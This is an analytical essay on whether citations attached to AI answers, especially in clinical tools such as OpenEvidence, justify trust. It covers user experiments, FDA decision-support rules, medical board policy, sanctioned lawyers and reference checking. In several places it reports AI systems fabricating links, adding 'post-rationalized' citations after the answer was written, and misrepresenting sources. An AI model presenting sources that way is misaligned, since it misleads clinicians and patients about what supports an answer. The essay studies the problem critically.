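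Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". Their test was narrower, because they replaced only one of the links in each summary. Within the margin of error, that one bad link could also have cancelled about half of the trust that links added. For irrelevant links on their own, the margin is so wide that the test shows very little.

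People can't react to a broken link if they never click it. Participants with links made about one extra click for every three pages compared with those without, and spent six seconds longer per page. Even if all the extra clicks were on references, six seconds leaves little time to read a source.

Two of the summaries contained mistakes before the researchers changed anything. The one about fighting inflation recommended measures against *deflation*, such as higher government spending, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Links still significantly increased trust in that summary, which is the study's clearest example of citations making a mistake more believable.

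The other faulty summary misstated the ages for which a source recommended a vaccine booster. Links didn't significantly raise trust in that summary or in the one about universal healthcare. People may be more cautious about medical topics, but there is also much less data for any single question. Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree than on graduates, which suggests that doctors might be less susceptible than the average participant. Neither experiment tested doctors as a group.

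### Stated habits and first impressions

People often say they value sources because they can check them, but some also treat sources as a sign that the work has been done. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied both attitudes in *When Should I Trust This?* through interviews, a survey and an experiment.

In interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29, one said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", which is close to the rival account. The same person had followed links from AI answers to websites that didn't exist. Another said they would click on a source, but probably not when in a rush. Some thought one credible source was enough for an answer, while another suggested at least ten.

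In the survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 94.7 per cent said they verified answers sometimes but not always, 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did. The 94.7 per cent figure doesn't show how often people check, since someone who verifies one answer in a hundred can truthfully say they sometimes do. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate unless proven otherwise. When asked why they double-check, 38.9 per cent chose high stakes as a reason.

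In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were deliberately wrong. The correct starting dose of labetalol was 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong answer gave 500 mg. Each screenshot showed source icons below the answer, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither. After at least 30 seconds, participants rated the chatbot. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated the chatbot again.

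Sources made little difference to the first ratings. Participants rated answers with source icons 3.79 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.66 for answers with a confidence percentage, and this gap could be due to chance. They trusted answers with source icons significantly more than those with percentages, but Warren and colleagues note that ratings often didn't differ from those for answers with no indicator. Once participants knew whether the answer was correct, the indicators no longer had an effect.

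That disappearance isn't very reassuring, because a doctor who looks up a dose isn't told afterward whether the answer was right, so the first impression is the one that affects the patient. First impressions were also a poor guide to the truth. Across the three topics, participants rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63.

The study's design may have kept the effects small, since participants couldn't click on the sources in a screenshot and nothing depended on their judgment. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which makes a chatbot, but it isn't clear that the company would benefit from weak effects.

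Comparing these results with those of Kim and colleagues shows why ratings alone can mislead. Adding links to Theta's wrong answers raised participants' ratings of the answers' justifications from 2.81 to 3.90, but participants agreed with those answers less often. Some opened the links and found the mistake, while others found the answer more credible and didn't check it. The average effect of a citation depends on the size of each group, so citations could help in an experiment where a quarter of people open links but do harm in a setting where almost nobody does.

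### The name on the source

A citation usually names its source, and readers may trust the answer because they trust that name. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK about their trust in AI answers and in the media brands those answers cite. More than 90 per cent of people who completely trusted the cited source trusted the answer, compared with about 25 per cent of those who were neutral about the source and about 10 per cent of those who completely distrusted it.

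AOP, a trade association for online publishers, commissioned the survey. AOP's members want AI companies to pay for their articles, and Reeves uses the results to argue that those companies depend on publishers' reputations. The pattern is also only a correlation. People who trust newspapers may be more trusting in general, and might have believed the answer without the newspaper's name.

Trust in a source seems to lead some readers to click through and others to stop at the AI answer. Almost half of those who trusted a source said they would click at least one link. But 32 per cent of those who completely trusted it said they would stop at the AI answer, close to the 35 per cent of those who completely distrusted it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, calls this a "trust U-curve" and suggests that some readers are satisfied with the AI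 answer when they trust the source it names.

These answers are self-reported, and people seem to overestimate how much they click. In the survey, 34 per cent said they would click at least one media link in a Google search with an AI summary, whereas Pew Research Center's browsing records showed clicks in about 1 per cent of visits. In an independent six-country survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), about a third of people also said they regularly clicked through from AI search answers.

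A famous medical journal could affect doctors the way a trusted newspaper affects the public. If an AI answer cites the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a doctor can reasonably infer that editors and reviewers examined the article, but they didn't examine what the AI wrote about it.

### When a citation is a good reason to believe

It can be reasonable to trust an answer more because it has a citation. The citation is informative if right answers include citations more often than wrong answers do.

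Suppose an AI tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. It cites a source for 90 per cent of the right answers and 45 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Answers with a citation | 720 | 90 | 89% |
| Answers without a citation | 80 | 110 | 42% |

A user who sees a citation should therefore raise their belief in the answer from 80 to 89 per cent, even without opening the source. The general rule uses odds, which are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

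odds after seeing a citation = odds before × (share of right answers with a citation ÷ share of wrong answers with a citation)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here the odds before are 80 ÷ 20 = 4 and the ratio is 90 ÷ 45 = 2, so the odds after are 4 × 2 = 8, or a probability of 8/9.

Suppose the tool also attaches citations to 90 per cent of its wrong answers. The ratio is 90 ÷ 90 = 1, so the odds that a cited answer is right stay at 4 to 1. Of the 900 answers with a citation, 720 are right, which is still 80 per cent. A reader who trusted an answer more because it had a citation would be making a mistake.

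Current tools probably resemble the second case more than the first. OpenEvidence advertises that every answer is sourced and cited. If so, its wrong answers have citations as often as its right ones, and a doctor can't tell them apart by whether a citation is present. Google's AI summaries sometimes lack citations, but Agnoli and colleagues found that those with citations scored no better on accuracy and completeness than those without.

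Citations would be more informative if tools declined to answer when they couldn't find good evidence. In Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism reported that chatbots were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer accurately. It also found that some fabricated links, and that licensing deals with news publishers didn't guarantee accurate citations.

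Readers may have learned to trust citations by reading books and articles, where finding a reference takes work and a bad one can embarrass the author. An AI company can add references with almost no effort. Ding and colleagues got their citations by pasting each finished answer into a search engine, which can return a plausible link for a wrong answer as well as a right one.

The participants in their experiment may still have been following a sensible rule, though it didn't work in that setting. The researchers assigned citations at random, so the likelihood ratio was 1, but the participants had no way of knowing this. If we treat the trust scores, roughly, as probabilities, one citation raised belief from 77 to 81 per cent. That would be the correct response if wrong answers had citations about 80 per cent as often as right ones.

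The table also shows that a missing citation can be more informative than a present one. In the first case, a missing citation should lower belief in the answer from 80 to 42 per cent. In the Theta experiment, 29 participants said they had submitted a different answer from Theta's when it gave no sources, and one described missing links as a "red flag". Distrusting uncited answers is reasonable if the tool normally cites its right answers, but it would be a bad policy in that experiment, because Kim and colleagues removed sources from right and wrong answers alike.

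### A few checkers on everyone's behalf

Trust in unopened citations could also be reasonable because other people open them. Few diners inspect a restaurant's kitchen, but they benefit if the owner expects an inspector. Similarly, visible citations let a few users, researchers and journalists find errors, and fear of bad publicity could push companies to improve their tools for everyone.

Companies do risk losing users' trust. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who had seen an indicator of confidence lost an average of 1.42 points of trust on a five-point scale when they learned the answer was wrong. They gained only 0.45 points when they learned it was right.

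Some evidence fits this defence. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (European Broadcasting Union, 2025) reports an audit by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, which found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45 per cent of answers. ASIS International reports that 37 per cent of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, down from 51 per cent in a BBC study published that February. The BBC study may have prompted companies to fix their products, but they were also releasing better models at the time and would probably have improved somewhat without it. The Tow Center's results point the other way, since its test of eight search tools found much the same problems as its previous study.

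The defence works best for errors that are easy to find. Users are likely to notice if a company's tool invents references, but may not notice if it misreads real articles. This may help explain why fabricated references have almost disappeared from tools that retrieve documents, while unsupported claims remain common. However, retrieval itself would also produce that pattern.

It also works better for errors that recur. Suppose that a tool repeatedly gives the same wrong dose. Assume that 1 per cent of users open the source, that 37 per cent of those end up with the right answer, as in the Theta experiment, and that 5 per cent of those report the problem, which is an invented figure. The chance that any one wrong answer leads to a report is:

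0.01 × 0.37 × 0.05 = 0.000185

On average, the company would receive its first report after about 5,400 wrong answers. That might take only days for a common question on a popular tool, and the correction would then protect many later patients. For an unusual combination of drug, age and kidney disease, the first report might never come, and reports can't prevent an error that appears only once.

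Professional auditors can find problems much faster than ordinary users because they open every source in their sample. This is a benefit of citations that doesn't require busy doctors to check anything. But an audit gives doctors a reason to trust a tool only if it tested the tool on questions like theirs and measured whether the sources support the answers. The audit of OpenEvidence by Lotan and colleagues didn't measure support, so it gives doctors little reason to believe a particular dose that OpenEvidence gives them.

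### More accurate answers without checking

The other defence is that a tool that writes from retrieved sources may give more accurate answers, even when nobody opens the sources. If so, people could be right to trust a tool with citations more than a chatbot that answers from memory, even if they never check the citations.

Suppose a retrieval tool is right 90 per cent of the time and a chatbot without retrieval is right 80 per cent of the time. If only the retrieval tool gives citations, a user who sees them can infer that the answer came from the more accurate system. This helps the user choose between products, but it doesn't help a doctor who uses the retrieval tool every day tell which of its answers are wrong, because its right and wrong answers both come with citations.

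The inference also fails if citations don't show how the tool produced the answer. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) cites a finding that in systems designed to retrieve documents first, up to 57 per cent of citations were "post-rationalized", meaning the model produced its answer and then found citations to fit. For those claims, retrieval may have supplied a reference without improving the answer. Because 57 per cent is an upper limit, other systems may do this less often, but users can't tell which citations were added afterwards.

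Retrieved text could make some answers worse. The same paper describes earlier research in which false citations led language models to produce more false statements. If a tool retrieves a web page with impressive but fake references, the model may give the page too much weight, as a human reader might.

Researchers could separate the effects of retrieval from those of visible citations by testing four groups of doctors. Two groups would get answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents, and two would get answers that the same model wrote from memory. Only one group in each pair would see citations. For the answers from memory, the researchers could add links afterwards, as Ding and colleagues did.

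If retrieval improves accuracy, doctors should make better decisions with retrieval-based answers even when they can't see the citations. If citations help doctors catch errors, doctors who see citations should reject more wrong answers than those who don't. If citations mainly make answers more credible, doctors who see them should accept more answers, both right and wrong. The researchers would need to record which sources the doctors opened, because citations could help the few who check them enough to hide harm to the rest.

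## Who is made responsible for checking

American law and medical regulators both treat the clinician as the person who checks. A company can keep software outside medical device regulation partly by letting clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations, and medical boards hold doctors responsible for what they do with those recommendations. Neither rule requires evidence that anyone opens a source, and the record of lawyers and academic reviewers suggests that people often neglect a duty to check. Other people and programs can do part of the checking, but the clinician still has to judge whether the evidence fits the patient.

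### Decision-support software in US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States and can require makers to get clearance or approval before selling them. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a device. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) sets out the four criteria for this exemption.

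The first three conditions are roughly that the software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work with medical information such as patient records and published studies, and must support a clinician's decision without dictating it. The fourth is that the maker must intend the software to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

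The fourth criterion requires software to make review possible, and the law treats that possibility as a reason to expect that clinicians will use their own judgment. But the test is what the maker intends, so software could pass even if clinicians never reviewed anything.

Aneesh Deoras, an acting division director at the FDA, told a March meeting for industry that software built on a language model can qualify for the exemption if it does enough to enable review (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The January guidance covers kinds of software and doesn't settle whether a particular product, such as OpenEvidence, is exempt.

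The FDA recommends providing much more than a link, although its recommendations aren't binding. In one example, software uses a database of clinical studies to rank cancer drugs for a patient. It qualifies because the clinician receives the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength (such as the number of patients and whether there was a comparison group), and a list of the studies that best match the patient. Similar software for depression doesn't qualify, because the maker doesn't provide the full reports or identify which studies best match the patient.

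A display like the one in the cancer example would have shown the doctor who asked about tamzoril that the study had 48 patients and no comparison group. The FDA also recommends that software point out missing information, which could have reminded the doctor that the tool had no information about the patient's kidneys. Because the agency wants sources to be available to the intended user, a link to a journal's login page may not be enough.

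FDA says less about whether clinicians use the information they are given. Some developers may need to run usability tests, but Deoras said FDA has no specific recommendations on which kind of test would show that software meets the fourth criterion. A developer could plant errors in the answers and count how many of them clinicians catch, but the guidance doesn't require this.

### Time-critical decisions and ordinary appointments

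In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Examples include sepsis alarms and programs that help decide whether to transfer a stroke patient. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, citing a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference.

For software that qualifies, by contrast, the FDA assumes that clinicians have "sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. Evidence from ordinary practice gives reason to doubt both. Iowa family doctors spent a median of one minute on a search, and only about one resident in eight could answer a test question on confidence intervals.

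The deadline in an ordinary appointment is less strict than in an emergency. Delay in treating a stroke can cause brain damage, whereas the deadline in the tamzoril case comes only from the appointment schedule. The doctor could read the study at lunch and phone the patient in the afternoon, who would lose only a few hours of pain relief.

But the FDA's stated reason is lack of time for review, and a doctor who decides before the patient leaves may have very little time. One of the agency's examples of software that fails the fourth criterion predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, which is far longer than a ten-minute appointment. Deoras explained that such a prediction leaves too little time to consider its basis, but added that not all software that predicts harm within 24 hours fails. Use in acute care also doesn't by itself determine whether software fails.

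The distinction therefore depends on whether a doctor *can* postpone a decision, but it protects patients only if doctors actually postpone it when they need to check. Automation bias can also persist without urgency, since the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and still followed wrong advice.

FDA has a practical reason for its rule. A doctor may use the same tool in a crowded clinic and at home in the evening, and a regulator can't classify software by how busy each user is. If software counted as a device whenever its users might be rushed, the exemption Congress created would cover almost nothing. This is a reason for the legal rule, but it isn't evidence that clinicians review sources in practice.

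### The medical boards' policy

State medical boards license and discipline American doctors but don't regulate AI tools. In April 2024, their national federation, FSMB, adopted a policy on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. It says the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm.

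A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give a rationale. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who rejects the recommendation should document the reasons and be prepared to defend them if the patient comes to harm. In either case, the policy also calls for a record of how the doctor used the tool's output. But only a doctor who disagrees with the tool has an explicit duty to write down reasons, so a cautious doctor might conclude that agreeing is safer.

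A doctor can also have a rationale without having checked the source. The tamzoril doctor could truthfully say that a published study supported 100 mg twice a day, but could have learned this from the citation alone. The policy requires doctors to apply their own judgment to AI output, but a board would find it hard to tell afterwards whether a doctor had read the source or just repeated its title.

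The federal exemption and the boards' policy can together leave a gap in checking. If software meets the four criteria, the FDA doesn't review it as a device, partly because the clinician can check its recommendations. The boards can discipline the clinician but have no authority over the software. If the clinician doesn't check, possibly nobody with a legal duty has compared the answer with its source.

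Any single answer is also unlikely to get a doctor disciplined. Suppose, using invented figures, that one AI answer in 1,000 is wrong and harms a patient because the doctor didn't check it, and that one such case in 20 leads to a complaint. A doctor would then face one complaint per 20,000 questions. At 37.1 questions a month, the average for physicians on OpenEvidence, that would take about 45 years. Most doctors have better reasons to be careful than fear of a complaint, but they would rarely learn from the disciplinary system that they had checked too little.

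FSMB describes its policies as guidance for state boards, and its 2024 policy may change. In May 2026, it announced a group to draft new recommendations on AI. According to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the group will reassess the 2024 policy and consider AI-driven decision support, but will concentrate on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision.

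### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts provide a partial test of whether a duty to check makes people check. Lawyers must answer for what they file, and anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists, yet some lawyers still file cases that an AI system invented.

In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules with a brief that cited nonexistent authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. In New York, another federal judge ended a case to penalize a lawyer for false citations. The judge later ordered that lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false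 citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

In November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the lawyer had also neglected clients and made false statements to courts, so the suspension doesn't show how severely the court would punish a lawyer only for failing to check citations.

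These cases show that a duty backed by penalties doesn't guarantee that lawyers will do even the easiest check. The duty may still have an effect, since nobody counts the invented cases that lawyers find and delete before filing. To measure the effect, researchers would need the rate of fabricated citations per brief, ideally in similar courts with and without a new penalty.

Doctors who rely on a wrong AI answer are in some ways less likely to be caught than lawyers who do. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes in a brief, and the New York order shows that a court can make the careless lawyer pay for that work. No opponent reads the AI answer behind a prescription. Errors in clinical tools also mostly involve real papers, so someone would have to read the papers to find them.

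### Academic reviewers who skip references

Many readers assume that peer reviewers, the experts who judge a paper before publication, check its references. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers, 30 of whom answered as reviewers. Twenty-three of the reviewers (76.7 per cent) said they didn't thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission.

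With only 30 reviewers, the true share could plausibly be between 59 and 88 per cent, or higher if some exaggerated their diligence. Of all respondents, 91.5 per cent said authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations, but 41.5 per cent said they pasted ready-made reference entries into their own papers without checking them. Reviewers appear to trust authors, who trust the websites that supply the entries.

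A paper on image recognition appeared under the wrong title in the reference lists of 16 conference papers. Xu and colleagues traced the mistake to a possible source, the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference submissions. None of the reviewers of those 16 papers got it corrected.

A larger survey helps explain why reviewers skip these checks. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 reviewers who had published at two large computing conferences. Lack of time was an obstacle for 87.7 per cent, 63.1 per cent had trouble finding the exact statement in the cited paper, and restricted access affected 40.4 per cent. Clinicians face much the same obstacles and usually have less time.

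Reviewers' duty to check citations was also unclear. Of the 188 reviewers who consulted their conference's guidelines, half said the guidelines didn't mention checking citations, and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. Reviewers who knew the guidelines better reported checking more citations and putting more effort into it. Clear instructions may help, but conscientious reviewers may also be more likely to read guidelines. Only about 3.5 per cent of the invited researchers completed the survey, so respondents may have cared about the subject more than most.

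Experts in medicine have also let a misused source through. Fang and colleagues recount how authors often cited a short letter from 1980 as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. The letter reported only that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20 per cent of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients. The letter was real, but its finding didn't apply to people taking opioids at home. A doctor who applies the tamzoril study to a patient with poor kidneys makes the same mistake.

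### Checks by editors, auditors and software

If clinicians often can't check AI answers themselves, someone else might. The table shows which of the four questions each alternative can answer, and whom the clinician then has to trust.

| Who or what checks | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is it good evidence? | Does it fit the patient? | Whom the doctor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
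| Editors of a pre-appraised reference | Yes, for their own text | Yes, for their own text | Yes | Only for broad groups | The editors and publisher |
| Independent auditors | On average | On average, if they measure it | Sometimes | No | The auditors, and the maker not to have made the tool worse since |
| Reference-checking software | Yes | No | No | No | The developer and the databases it searches |
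| Support-checking software | Indirectly | Yes, with errors | No | No | The developer |
| EvidenceGrade | No | No | Yes | No | OpenEvidence |

**Editors.** A doctor who looks up tamzoril in a reference whose editors have already appraised the evidence is checking the AI tool's recommendation rather than its citation. This can expose errors that the cited article would not, such as leaving out a larger trial. The entry may also give a lower dose for people with poor kidney function, but the doctor still has to know that the patient has it.

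Editors can also judge evidence in more detail than a single grade allows. BMJ Best Practice, a pre-appraised reference, explains that under GRADE, a widely used method for rating evidence, authors should ideally rate each outcome separately because the quality of the evidence often varies. In the tamzoril case, they could rate the evidence on pain relief separately from the evidence on side effects in older adults. If they also give an overall rating, they usually use the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision.

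The GhostCite survey gives some reason for caution about editors too, but only indirectly, because its respondents were computing researchers who review papers alongside their main jobs, whereas appraising evidence is the job of a medical reference's editors. Coverage is the clearer limitation, since formal reviews and guidelines cover only a small fraction of the questions that arise in practice (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*).

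**Auditors.** An independent audit lets all of a tool's users benefit from one round of checking. If auditors checked 300 randomly chosen claims and found support for all of them, they could be fairly confident, by the rule of thumb used earlier, that fewer than 1 per cent of the tool's claims were unsupported. At three minutes per claim, the work would take 15 hours, which is very little for a tool with hundreds of thousands of users.

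An audit can help a hospital choose a product, but it can't show a doctor which answer is wrong. It also describes the version the auditors tested, and companies update their models often. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes a complaint that specialists in evaluating medical information have been excluded from assessing the tool. Outsiders can still test its answers by asking it questions, as Lotan and colleagues did.

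Professional bodies have begun to ask for this kind of oversight. FSMB recommends that hospitals give physicians reports on each tool's performance and review the tools regularly. The American Medical Association (AMA) also calls for audits in its new policies, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

The GhostCite team built CiteVerifier, a reference-checking program that searches databases and the web for each cited title and flags the citation if it finds no close match. It flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million citations in 56,381 computing papers. Sixteen people spent about a month checking the flagged citations by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid, so 71 per cent of the flags were false alarms.

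The program wrongly flagged fewer than one citation in 1,000, but invalid citations were so rare that most of its flags were still wrong. Xu and colleagues couldn't count the fakes it missed, and it would miss a fabricated reference whose title closely resembles that of a real paper. Clinical tools that retrieve documents rarely invent references, so such a program would find few fakes in their answers.

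Support-checking software, which compares a claim with its source, addresses the more common problem but makes more mistakes. In the audit of Google's AI summaries, HallOumi flagged 46 of 100 statements as unsupported, while human coders flagged only 33. If the coders were right, at least 13 of the program's 46 flags (28 per cent) were false alarms.

A doctor could choose which citations to check better by using even an imperfect program than by relying on surprise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 cited claims are unsupported, and that a program flags 80 of these along with 90 of the 900 supported claims. A doctor who opened the source for every flagged claim would make 170 checks and could find up to 80 errors, or about one for every two checks. In the earlier example, a doctor who checked only surprising answers in their own field caught 30 errors out of 100.

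The flags would become less useful as the AI tool improved. If only 10 claims in 1,000 were unsupported, the same program would flag 8 of them, along with 99 supported claims. The doctor would have to check about 13 flagged claims to find each error and might well start ignoring the flags. Doctors might also assume that unflagged claims had been verified, although the program would still miss a fifth of the unsupported ones.

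A company could avoid both problems by running the program before showing the answer, and removing or rewriting any sentence that fails. This would lose some correct sentences, but it wouldn't depend on the doctor having time to check. It would work less well if the same model wrote and checked the sentences, because the model could misread a source the same way twice.

### Evidence grades from the tool itself

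Daniel Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade first determines whether it can grade a question, then scores every paper it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance. A model then combines the scores, he said, taking account of study design, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they address the question.

The feature builds on GRADE but condenses the result into one letter. B and C fall between the A and D grades described earlier. A B means suitable studies with notable limitations, such as modest numbers of patients. A C means either weaker material, such as expert opinion, or better studies with several serious flaws.

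The letter grade could help clinicians appraise papers, which they do badly in a hurry. But it rates the papers, not the sentences the tool writes about them. Suppose the tool cited the placebo-controlled trial of tamzoril, in which the drug barely affected pain. The trial was randomized and had 240 patients, so it might earn a B. If the tool then wrote that tamzoril relieves pain, the B would make that false statement look moderately well supported.

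The grade also depends on which sources the search finds. A large trial that contradicts the answer can't lower the grade if the system fails to retrieve it. The company's "Highly Relevant" label has the same weakness, because it comes from the OpenEvidence retrieval algorithm, the same kind of system that finds the sources.

Doctors could also misread the letter. *Evidence Grades*, a library guide from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, warns that grades aren't standardized across sources. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, gives an A when it recommends a service and is highly certain that the benefit is substantial. An A from EvidenceGrade rates only the evidence, which may show that a treatment doesn't work.

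OpenEvidence presents its automated grading as a complement to expert appraisal and a starting point for improvement. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes plans by the group behind GRADE to automate as well. But the launch coverage gives no figures for how often OpenEvidence's grades match those of experts. An independent team could measure this by having trained reviewers grade a random sample of answers without seeing the company's letter grades.

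### The case for keeping the duty on clinicians

The best reason to keep clinicians responsible is that they know the patient. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* quotes John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, as saying that patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". No editor or auditor could have known about the tamzoril patient's kidneys. Her chart might have given a tool that information, but the tool still couldn't examine her.

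Shifting the duty elsewhere could also make doctors less careful. FSMB warns that overreliance on AI can cause misdiagnosis and a loss of skill. A doctor who never compares an answer with a study may become worse at noticing when the two conflict. The GhostCite survey gives this worry some indirect support, since nearly everyone assigned responsibility to the authors and most reviewers didn't check thoroughly. Doctors who believed the company had checked every answer might also fail to check thoroughly.

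A patient who is harmed also needs someone to hold accountable. A medical board can investigate a doctor and take away their licence, but it has no such power over a software company. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* keeps ultimate clinical responsibility with the physician, even when a team provides the care.

There are good reasons to hold doctors responsible for the treatment they choose, but those reasons don't require doctors to check every citation themselves. Doctors already act on blood tests without repeating them. The laboratory is responsible for measuring correctly, and the doctor is responsible for ordering the right test and deciding what the result means for the patient. Similarly, the maker of an AI tool could be responsible for whether its sentences match its sources, and auditors could test this. The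 doctor would still decide whether the evidence applies to the patient.

This division would leave doctors with a duty they could realistically meet. For tamzoril, they would find out which patients the study excluded and compare that with their own patient's chart. The maker could help by showing the exclusion criteria beside the dose. Doctors would still need to open the source when the display left something out or when a mistake could be dangerous, but they would have more time to do so without a long list of other references to check.
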